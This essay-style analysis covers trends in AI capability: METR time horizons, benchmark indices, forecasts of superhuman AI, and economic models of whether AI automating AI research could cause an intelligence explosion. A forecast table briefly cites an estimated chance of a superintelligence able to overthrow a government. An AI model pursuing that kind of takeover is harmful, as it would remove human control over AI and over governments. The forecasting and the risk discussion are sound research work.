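P is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a person, h is the horizon and k sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. If h is two hours and k is 1, the system completes 80 per cent of half-hour tasks and 20 per cent of eight-hour tasks. The horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks a system can complete, not how long it can keep working. AI systems are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

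In the first results, the time horizon rose from two seconds for OpenAI's GPT-2, released in 2019, to about 50 minutes for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025, doubling about every seven months. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) repeated the calculation with more tasks. The brackets give 95 per cent error ranges where METR published them.

| Models included | Doubling time, original 170 tasks | Doubling time, enlarged set of 228 tasks |
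|---|---|---|
| 2019 onwards | 196 days (162–223) | 196 days |
| 2023 onwards | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) |
| 2024 onwards | 109 days | 89 days |

METR added much longer tasks in November 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026). Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks AI can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

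The horizons of individual systems are much less certain than the trend. *How to game the METR plot* criticises people for drawing large conclusions from only 14 tasks in the range that mattered. It notes that Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed about 60 per cent of tasks lasting one to two hours, yet got a horizon of 59 minutes because it failed every task lasting two to four hours, which lowered the fitted curve. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that errors in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but changed the doubling time by less than 10 per cent. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same amount moves the whole line up or down without changing its slope. The slope could be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to better people, because long tasks would then look shorter than they are. ErnestScribbler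 has asked METR for the data to check this.

### Whether progress has sped up

The doubling times in the table get shorter the later the series starts, which suggests that progress sped up around 2023 or 2024. Some of this apparent speed-up may come from the tasks used to measure it. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-analysed the results without assuming that tasks get steadily harder for AI as they take people longer, and found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The leading systems passed through this easier range between GPT-4 in 2023, at about 3.5 minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, at about an hour, which is also when the trend seems to speed up.

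But progress stayed fast afterwards. Claude Opus 4.5 came out nine months after Claude 3.7 Sonnet and had a horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes, which works out to one doubling every 113 days. That is close to the latest figure of 3.6 months, or about 110 days. These numbers depend on few systems, but they look more like a single lasting speed-up than a pace that keeps rising.

A forecast Cotra made in January 2026 provides an out-of-sample test. As she recounts in *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, the trend from 2019 to 2025 implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026, but she guessed 24, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40. METR measured about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February, and by November the horizon had reached a working week, at the top of her range. METR had changed its tasks in the meantime, so the comparison is rough, but the old seven-month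 doubling trend clearly predicted too short a horizon.

*METR Time Horizons* attributed the faster pace to a surge of spending on reinforcement learning, in which a system practises tasks and a program rewards it for success. It predicted that progress would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once this training took up a large share of computing budgets, but there was no sign of a slowdown by November 2026.

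### Telling an exponential from a superexponential

Suppose the horizon starts at five hours and first doubles in four months. The table compares a steady exponential curve with a superexponential one, on which each doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the last.

| Months later | Every doubling takes four months | Each doubling is 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 14 hours | 15 hours |
| 12 | 40 hours | 52 hours |
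| 24 | 320 hours | about 2,100 hours |
| 36 | 2,560 hours | about 19 million hours |
| 40 | 5,120 hours | infinite |

After a year the two curves differ by only 30 per cent. The error range for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, a factor of about 12, so one measurement that uncertain could not separate the curves even after two years. Several good measurements might, but METR considered its earlier tasks unreliable above 16 hours, and both curves reach that level within seven months. The newer tasks extend beyond that, but most of the times given for humans to complete them are estimates.

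METR found that an exponential fitted the results up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. It also rejected a logistic curve because growth had shown no sign of slowing, though growth could still slow later.

The best-known superexponential forecast is *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and others. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* finds little support in METR's own figures for a blow-up. It finds more support when it compares AI with people's actual success rates, which is arguably fairer because people also fail more often on long tasks.

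An infinite time horizon, unlike an infinite population, would not be absurd. It would mean that a system succeeds at least half the time however long the task takes a person. A system could reach that point with limited abilities and without suddenly changing the world.

### Epoch AI's combined index

The Epoch Capabilities Index puts many different benchmarks on one scale, a method that Genewein and colleagues call benchmark stitching. It works like comparing pupils who sat different exams when some of them sat both. Each system has an ability C, each benchmark has a difficulty D and a steepness a, and Epoch AI looks for the values that best reproduce all the known scores:

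expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A system whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 per cent on it. When systems start to get nearly everything right on an old benchmark, later systems are measured on harder ones, and the scale has no maximum. Epoch AI set the scale's arbitrary units by assigning 130 points to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, and 150 to GPT-5, from August 2025.

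Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that GPT-6 Astra has 166 points by this measure and Claude Fable 5.1 has 164. A single score hides differences between subjects. GPT-6 Astra has 170 in mathematics, but in software engineering Claude Fable 5.1 leads it by 167 to 164.

Progress on this index also sped up in spring 2024. Epoch AI reported in late 2025 that the best score had risen by about 8 points a year before then and by about 15 a year since. GPT-6 Astra scored 16 points higher than GPT-5 little more than a year later, so publicly released systems have kept up the faster pace without clearly exceeding it.

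Progress may have been faster inside Anthropic. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) reports that the company's own version of the index rose about twice as fast in the year to October 2026 as in the year before. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives a range of about 1.3 to 3 times for this speedup. But the estimate is based on few systems. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) replotted the points and found that they also fit a jump when Anthropic introduced Mythos, a larger family of models, followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before. A jump from a larger model would not by itself lead to further acceleration.

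Whether AI progress looks exponential also depends on the unit. The index rises roughly in a straight line, while the time horizon rises exponentially. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that neither can settle how fast AI is really improving. Each degree on a thermometer stands for the same amount of warming, but nobody has a scale on which each step stands for the same gain in ability. This is a serious problem for fitting a hyperbola to AI progress, because a change of units could create or remove the blow-up date. The problem is less serious for population and output. Researchers can still say that one AI system is better than another, and that it can do work earlier ones could not.

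### Paid work and unsolved problems

The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on real freelance projects that clients paid for. Judges compare the AI's work with a human professional's, and the score is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good. When Mazeika and colleagues (2025) introduced the test in *Remote Labor Index*, the best agent scored 2.5 per cent. In November 2026, Anthropic reported a score of 41.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

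The score rose sixteenfold in about 13 months. It can't do so again because it cannot exceed 100 per cent, so growth rates describe it poorly. The result is still among the best evidence of practical ability, because the projects were work that people wanted done and were not chosen for being easy to grade by program. However, AI still failed to complete more than half of the projects, and a perfect score would show only that it matches competent professionals.

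Mathematics provides evidence about abilities beyond that, without the need to time human experts. In 2026 AI systems solved problems that the best mathematicians had failed to solve. Besides the Navier–Stokes result, Genewein and colleagues list a computer-checked proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns how much faster quantum computers can be than ordinary ones. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics, followed in November and was also found with AI.

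Solved problems don't show that AI is better at every part of mathematics. Failed attempts don't make the news, so a list of solved problems can't give a success rate. Choosing a good question is also a different skill from answering one. The mathematician Daniel Litt attended a summit at OpenAI where the participants took as their premise that AI will become robustly superhuman at mathematics. In *The End of Mathematics* (2026), Litt describes, but doesn't predict, a future in which this happens and mathematical progress still stalls.

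### From test results to superhuman AI

The trends in this section measure things much closer to machine intelligence than population or energy use. But superhuman AI would have to excel at nearly all intellectual work, and most of these tests cover tasks that a computer can grade, which companies can train AI on directly. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) explains that reinforcement learning has worked well for coding and mathematics but is harder to apply where success is vague or slow to confirm, as in choosing a research direction.

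METR's November study therefore included tasks that need judgment. In one, AI systems designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. In another, the systems scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. But they are improving. Faisal reports that METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, while a year earlier every system was clearly below it. There are too few such tasks to show a trend.

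Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares METR's trend with AI's performance on tasks that OpenAI and Google employees gave it in their own work. On these tasks, the horizon for 80 per cent success was about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Estimates for the same systems based on METR's tests were 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google. Part of the gap could have causes other than AI's ability, since employees may assign tasks that nobody could complete.

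A fixed 41-fold gap would only delay the dates the benchmark trend predicts, by about 19 months at the present pace, because it amounts to a little over five doublings. Naam's more damaging claim is that the gap has been growing, by roughly a factor of three since June according to Faisal. If that continues, the benchmark trend overstates how fast AI is improving at real work, and dates taken from it will be too early. A few months of data from two companies aren't enough to settle this, and the Remote Labor Index suggests the opposite, because progress has lately been fastest on real projects.

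METR replies that it found similar exponential trends in other fields, though the time horizons differed greatly. It expects them to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. We therefore can't use a single horizon to predict when AI will be able to do everything, because the last few abilities could take much longer than the rest.

Long tasks also often lack human reference times. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks in its enlarged set that take eight hours or more, and no one can time an expert on a task that takes ten years. At the present pace, the horizon would grow from a working week to a working year of 2,000 hours by the middle of 2028, and to a working life of 80,000 hours by early 2030. At the old seven-month pace, it would reach those lengths in 2030 and 2033. These are estimates of when AI could do what a skilled person does with enough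 time. Such a system would work faster than people, and possibly more cheaply, but the trend doesn't show whether it would have better ideas than the best people. Evidence for that has to come from open problems, in mathematics and in fields where results are harder to check.

### What forecasters expect

People who follow these trends closely gave very different forecasts in November 2026. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, expects "Minimal AGI" fairly soon, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026). He uses the term for a system that can do the kinds of thinking people can typically do, a lower standard than superhuman AI. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel set out his forecast in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), then hosted a debate between Kokotajlo and the researcher Ege Erdil, published as *AI researchers debate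 what we should do next* (2026). Christiano, who argued with Garfinkel about economic history, gave the most alarming forecast, which Mowshowitz (2026) discusses in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*.

| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano | Superintelligence that could overthrow the government | 1 in 3 within a year, if nobody slows down |
| Legg | "Minimal AGI" | 65% before 2028 |
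| Kokotajlo | AI better than any human expert, through an intelligence explosion | Over 50% before 2029 |
| Erdil | The same | About 20% before 2029 |
| Patel | AI at least as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Erdil | Full automation | Median of 2040 |

The disagreement is partly about how far success at tasks with checkable results will carry over to other tasks. Patel was impressed by how fast AI advanced in mathematics and thinks it will do the same in AI research. Automated researchers would then make many years' worth of progress in one year. Earlier in 2026, he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. Both he and Cotra have moved their forecasts to earlier dates as results came in.

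We should not treat these forecasts as independent, because the forecasters have all seen the same few graphs and mathematical results. If those are misleading, the forecasts will all be wrong together. The forecasters also agree more than their dates suggest. Even Erdil gives a one-in-five chance to something that would transform the world within about two years, and he and Kokotajlo both thought this called for serious preparation.

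Some of their predictions will be easy to check. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027. Erdil expects AI that year to be able to beat any video game on the Steam store and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed.

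## AI that does AI research

Patel and Kokotajlo both expect AI to improve much faster once it can do AI research. There is some support for this in economic history, because growth sped up while greater output still led to more people, who had more ideas. AI could restore that loop, since a company can add AI researchers by buying chips and running more copies of the same system.

### Minds that money can buy

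Davidson set out this argument in his 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, where he defined explosive growth as more than 30 per cent a year, about ten times the present rate. As in Roodman's example, growth accelerates when an economy can use its output to get more of everything that produces it. Today, it can use output to get more machines but not more people, and this holds growth back. AI that could do people's work would remove the limit. Davidson thought nobody should be confident that explosive growth will come this century, or that it won't.

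The supply of AI workers could grow very quickly. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective computing power, which combines the gains from better chips, bigger budgets and better algorithms, grows about tenfold a year. If that lasted ten years, companies could run ten billion copies of a system for every one they run now. Even with no increase in spending, the computing cost of a given job would fall to about a quarter of its previous level each year, so work that costs $1 billion today would cost a little under $1,000 after ten years. But more capable systems may need more computing power per copy, in which case their numbers would grow more slowly.

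Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu reviewed nine objections to this argument in their 2023 paper *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*. For example, governments might restrict AI, companies might fail to make it do what they want, or automation might spread too slowly for growth to jump. Some inputs, such as energy and land, might also be hard to expand. They thought most of the objections were unlikely to be decisive, but that regulation and physical bottlenecks remained open questions. They concluded that explosive growth was plausible if AI could replace human labour broadly, but that high confidence in it was unwarranted.

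Physical bottlenecks seem to deserve the most weight. An economy that grows by 30 per cent a year doubles in less than three years, and its mines and power stations would have to grow almost as fast. But AI could improve its own software without any new mines. This smaller feedback loop could run for some time before its effects showed in the wider economy, and most of the recent work on an intelligence explosion is about this loop.

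### The condition for acceleration

Ord starts from an equation that Jones introduced to explain economic growth, and applies it to AI software:

dA/dt = δ·L^λ·A^(1−β)

A is software efficiency, or how much research the software can do with a given amount of computing power. L is the amount of research labour and δ is its productivity. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, accounts for researchers duplicating one another's work. If λ is 0.8, doubling the number of researchers makes progress only 1.74 times as fast. β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as the easy ones run out.

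Dividing both sides by A gives a growth rate of δ·L^λ·A^(−β). With a fixed number of human researchers, this rate falls as A rises, so progress slows.

Now suppose that AI systems do all the research, and do it as well as people. If C is the computing power they run on, the amount of labour is

L = CA

because software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many researchers. Putting this into the first equation gives

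dA/dt = δ·C^λ·A^(1+λ−β)

Ord writes the new exponent as r = 1 + λ − β. If C stays fixed, this is the same law that von Foerster and Roodman fitted to population and output, with a scale effect B of λ − β. Growth is hyperbolic when r > 1, that is, when λ > β. Each doubling of efficiency then speeds progress more by adding to the research effort than it slows progress by using up easy ideas.

The table shows two cases. In both, λ is 0.8 and the first doubling of efficiency takes a year. The value of r is 1.3 when β is 0.5 and 0.7 when β is 1.1.

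| Doubling of efficiency | Time taken if r = 1.3 | Time taken if r = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 12 months | 12 months |
| 2nd | 9.7 months | 14.8 months |
| 3rd | 7.9 months | 18.2 months |
| 5th | 5.2 months | 27.6 months |
| 10th | 1.8 months | 78 months |
| First ten together (about a thousandfold) | 4.7 years | 30 years |

With r at 1.3, infinitely many doublings fit into 5.3 years. With r at 0.7, there is no explosion. Progress continues but slows down, and it slows only because the table holds computing power fixed. If companies kept adding chips at a steady rate, efficiency in this case would settle into steady exponential growth, with about 2.7 doublings for every doubling of computing power.

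Since A stands for efficiency, the model describes more and more researchers of the same quality. Ord calls this a labour explosion and points out that nobody has yet properly modelled an explosion of intelligence. The model could understate what would happen, because the AI researchers could work on making their successors cleverer. It could also overstate what would happen, because even unlimited computing power might not make today's kind of AI good at work that no program can grade.

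### Growth without a blow-up date

Economists who use this equation usually treat any growth faster than exponential as hyperbolic. Ord shows that this is a result of writing the law as a power of A. Another possible law is

dA/dt = A·log A

This law could arise if A is the number of AI researchers and each one's contribution grows with the logarithm of that number, because they learn a little from one another. The logarithm of A then grows exponentially. If the logarithm doubles every year, an A that starts at 10 reaches 100 after one year, 10,000 after two and 100 million after three. The growth rate keeps rising, but A is always finite. Kurzweil, the best-known proponent of the Singularity, did not expect a mathematical singularity, in which A would become infinite by some date. In a 2003 exchange with Vinge and Moravec, he preferred this law because he found it hard to see how a finite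 world could produce infinite knowledge.

By itself this correction matters little, because the law is a special case between the exponential and the hyperbola, and it would no longer hold if diminishing returns were slightly stronger. Ord's other correction, that real improvements come in steps, is more important. Someone has to design, train and test each new system before it can help with the next. Ord calls the length of each cycle the generation time.

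Under the law dA/dt = A², which has an r of 2, if A starts at 1 and grows continuously, it reaches infinity after one unit of time. If the same law applies in steps, so that each generation adds A² to A, the sequence is 1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806, 3,263,442. If every generation takes a year, A is still finite after any number of years. To reach infinity by a fixed date, the process needs infinitely many generations before that date, so the generation time has to shrink towards zero fast enough for the total to be finite. Generations lasting a year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter of a year and so on shrink too slowly, because they add up to an infinite time.

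Once the generations shrink fast enough, the size of each improvement hardly matters. Even adding 1 to A each time makes A infinite in a finite time. Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI, gave an example in 1985. Suppose AI systems design computer chips and run on them. If the first doubling of chip speed takes two years, the next takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on, the speed becomes infinite after four years. But if no generation can take less than three months, the speed eventually doubles every three months, which is sixteenfold growth a year.

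Some loops in AI research are already short. A system needs only seconds to rewrite the program that supplies its tools, but better training methods take months, and a successor to today's best chip-making machines could take decades. Ord expects the short loops to run out of improvements quickly unless the slower parts change too. He therefore thinks growth would probably accelerate while AI replaces people in the loop, then continue at a new, faster exponential rate, and finally level off. This pattern resembles Hanson's growth modes more than Roodman's curve.

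This makes an explosion hard to recognise from measurements. If some measure of ability grew by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next and 30 per cent in the third, its growth would be superexponential, but it would never reach infinity even if the pattern continued. Whether there is a blow-up date depends on how the loop behaves at levels nobody has reached, so measurements cannot prove that there is one. Ord suggests requiring the leading companies to report their generation times, which would at least show whether the loop is getting shorter.

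### How fast ideas get harder to find

The philosopher David Thorstad, in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, gives drug research as an example of ideas getting harder to find. A billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research led to more than forty new drug approvals in the United States in the 1950s, but less than one in the 2000s. Thorstad also cites the best-known study of the subject, *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, which Jones published in 2020 with Nicholas Bloom and two other economists. They found that the research behind Moore's law became 18 times less productive between 1971 and 2014. Chips kept improving at the same pace only because companies put far more labour and capital into the work.

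This shows that β is above zero for chips. It doesn't show that β is greater than λ. If A grows at a steady rate, the growth rate in Jones's equation is constant, and it follows that

λ/β = growth rate of A / growth rate of L

Under Moore's law, chip capacity doubles every two years, or about 21 times between 1971 and 2014. Research increased 18-fold over the same period, which is about four doublings. The ratio of λ to β is therefore about 5, far above the 1 that an explosion requires. If better chips could do chip research in proportion to their capacity, each generation would come faster than the one before, even as ideas got harder to find. The long delay in building factories would slow this loop, but falling research productivity is compatible with an explosion if the extra research produces enough improvement.

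For the American economy as a whole, the figures of Bloom and co-authors imply a ratio of only about a third.

AI software probably lies between these cases. In 2024, Erdil, Besiroglu and Anson Ho applied similar methods to several kinds of software and found ratios on both sides of 1, including about 0.8 for a leading chess program and somewhat more than 1 for image recognition. Estimates this close to the threshold can't settle the question, particularly because nobody knows exactly how much research went into the programs.

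### Whether experiments are the bottleneck

AI researchers need time to think and computing power to test their ideas by training models. The answer for AI software depends heavily on which of these has limited progress so far. Genewein and colleagues give a cautious figure of threefold yearly improvement in algorithms and a higher figure of sixfold. They report that the computing power used for the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year. The table assumes that computing power for experiments has grown at the same pace and that the number of researchers has doubled every year.

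| What has limited progress | λ/β if algorithms improve threefold a year | λ/β if they improve sixfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers | 1.6 | 2.6 |
| Computing power for experiments | 0.8 | 1.3 |

In the left-hand column, an explosion occurs only if researchers, rather than experiments, were the limit. The bottom row favors an explosion because it also assumes that better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs. If useful experiments always have to be about as large as the newest models, AI can't run more of them by improving its software, and the loop depends on new chips.

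In practice both inputs matter. A simple way to include them is to give labour a share a of the research effort and computing power the rest, which changes the exponent to

r = 1 + aλ − β

In the faster example above, λ was 0.8, β was 0.5 and r was 1.3. If labour's share is a half, r falls to 0.9 and there is no explosion.

People who know the work well disagree about how much additional labour speeds up AI progress. Anthropic estimated that doubling the overall pace of progress would take roughly ten times the productivity gain it had observed, or about 40 times normal productivity. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, disputes this estimate and guesses that making researchers work about five times as fast would be enough. If the pace of progress is proportional to labour raised to a fixed power, that power is 0.43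 on Redwood Research's guess and 0.19 on Anthropic's estimate. A fourfold gain in productivity would then speed up progress by 80 per cent or 30 per cent, respectively.

Neither number comes from an experiment. One piece of evidence suggests that computing power is scarce. In August 2026 OpenAI restricted work on its strongest model, Astra, for security reasons, and researchers used much less computing power on that kind of model the following week. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that increased use by other models offset about 85 per cent of the fall. Researchers evidently had other experiments waiting. But those experiments weren't necessarily all worth running, and better researchers, human or artificial, might learn as much from fewer.

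### How much of the research AI does

OpenAI and Anthropic have both begun to publish measurements of how much AI contributes to their AI research. By mid-August 2026, agents at OpenAI were doing 3.1 working days of activity for every working day of its research staff, whereas before June they had done less than the staff. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* reports that the value of that use at list prices has recently doubled about every month. OpenAI believes it has reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can do well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It wants an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

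OpenAI followed this up in November with *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). EconoTimes reported some of the results in *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

| Task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Would take a person 2 to 4 hours | 23% completed without help | 46% completed without help |
| Would take a person 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

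Success rates also varied with the type of work, from 79 per cent for monitoring training runs to 25 per cent for writing the code that runs finished models. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that some researchers use up to $23,000 worth of AI a day and that OpenAI still considers people central to the work.

Anthropic estimates that its model Claude leads 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking that share, how well people oversee the agents, and how the company divides its computing power. The company plans to let outside evaluators check the figures.

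These numbers show rapid automation, but they don't measure how much faster AI improves as a result. If Claude did 26 per cent of a fixed amount of work and people spent no time on that share, the same staff could finish everything about 1.35 times as fast. The gain is smaller if much of what Claude does is work that nobody would otherwise have done. It could be larger if Claude does the jobs that used to delay everyone else.

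Counts of code have a similar weakness. Thomas Kwa of METR argues that a large rise in the amount of code can accompany a much smaller gain in research. If researchers spend half their time coding, and each project needs coding and other work in fixed proportions, even instant coding would only double the number of projects. If the amount of code more than doubles, people must be using code more freely, perhaps to test ideas they would once have thought too unpromising. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with his assumptions.

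The remaining work is also likely to be the hardest to automate. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* distinguishes engineering, such as writing code and overseeing training, from research. OpenAI found that high-level planning accounts for only a tiny part of what its agents produce. In the six months before its September report, people stepped in at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. OpenAI expects the tasks that AI does worst to take up more of its researchers' time and become the bottleneck, much as the slow sector does in Nordhaus's economy.

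Outsiders see only part of the evidence on how much AI is speeding up AI research. Anthropic gave METR access to private data for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep rivals from using it to speed up their own work. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the debate. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thinks those models may already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

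Published algorithms provide evidence that doesn't depend on the companies. *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?*, a METR note from August 2026, found no appreciable acceleration in the public record of algorithmic optimisation, although AI has sped up some other fields. The result puzzled METR because in January, researchers using a simple model and very little computing power had improved on the best known answers to all five optimisation problems they tried. Companies may be keeping their best algorithms secret. If they aren't, AI can evidently make many individual discoveries without speeding up a field as a whole.

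None of the published figures measures r directly. To estimate it, a company would have to report how much its algorithms improved, how much human and AI labour went into them, and how much computing power the experiments used. The data would also have to cover a period in which these changed at different rates, but at present they all rise together.

### Thorstad's case against the growth assumptions

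Thorstad accepts, for the sake of argument, that AI may approach human intelligence. He disputes the version of the singularity hypothesis in which self-improving machines then become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people through a long period of accelerating growth. He considers this an extraordinary claim, so he thinks its defenders need excellent evidence, not just a demonstration that it is possible. In one of Bostrom's models, for example, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. Thorstad cites von Foerster's population curve as a warning against assuming that such growth will last.

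He is right that fast growth at the start is poor evidence of fast growth later. Genewein and colleagues, who think AI progress may well accelerate, agree that sustained hyperbolic growth is a strong assumption. Ord's work on generation times gives another reason to doubt the end of Bostrom's curve, where almost all of the thousandfold rise happens in a period too short for many rounds of training.

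Thorstad's objection that ideas are getting harder to find is less successful. The models he criticises can include that effect, and in his own example of computer chips, the models would still predict acceleration if the chips could do the research. He also relied on forecasters who thought Moore's law had already ended or would end this decade, but computation has kept getting cheaper.

Another reply to Thorstad is that a much weaker hypothesis than the version he considers would still matter. Ord points out that if AI made research ten times as fast and the speed then stayed constant, each year would bring a decade of progress at the old pace. This requires neither hyperbolic growth nor an r above 1. It also doesn't require a machine that exceeds people as far as people exceed mice, which is roughly the gap Thorstad has in mind. Superhuman AI is a much lower bar, and a tenfold speed-up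 could bring it early even if progress levelled off soon afterwards.

The burden of proof is harder to assign than Thorstad suggests. A tenfold speed-up will seem extraordinary to someone who treats steady progress as normal, but someone who has just watched the number of working agents overtake the number of working researchers in a single summer may find it stranger to expect no speed-up at all. Still, a tenfold speed-up is a large claim. If Anthropic's estimate of the effect of labour is right, even making researchers 40 times as productive would only double the pace of progress.

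Thorstad's most difficult question is what it means for intelligence to grow by a large factor. Computing capacity that doubles every two years grows about 33 million times in fifty years, and he doubts that AI has become 33 million times more intelligent in any sense that would help the argument. The equation for r has the same gap, because it includes the number of researchers but not how good they are. Large numbers of AI agents have achieved a great deal where a computer can check the answer, as when thousands of OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem. It is much less clear how much better ten thousand mediocre judges of research directions would be than one.
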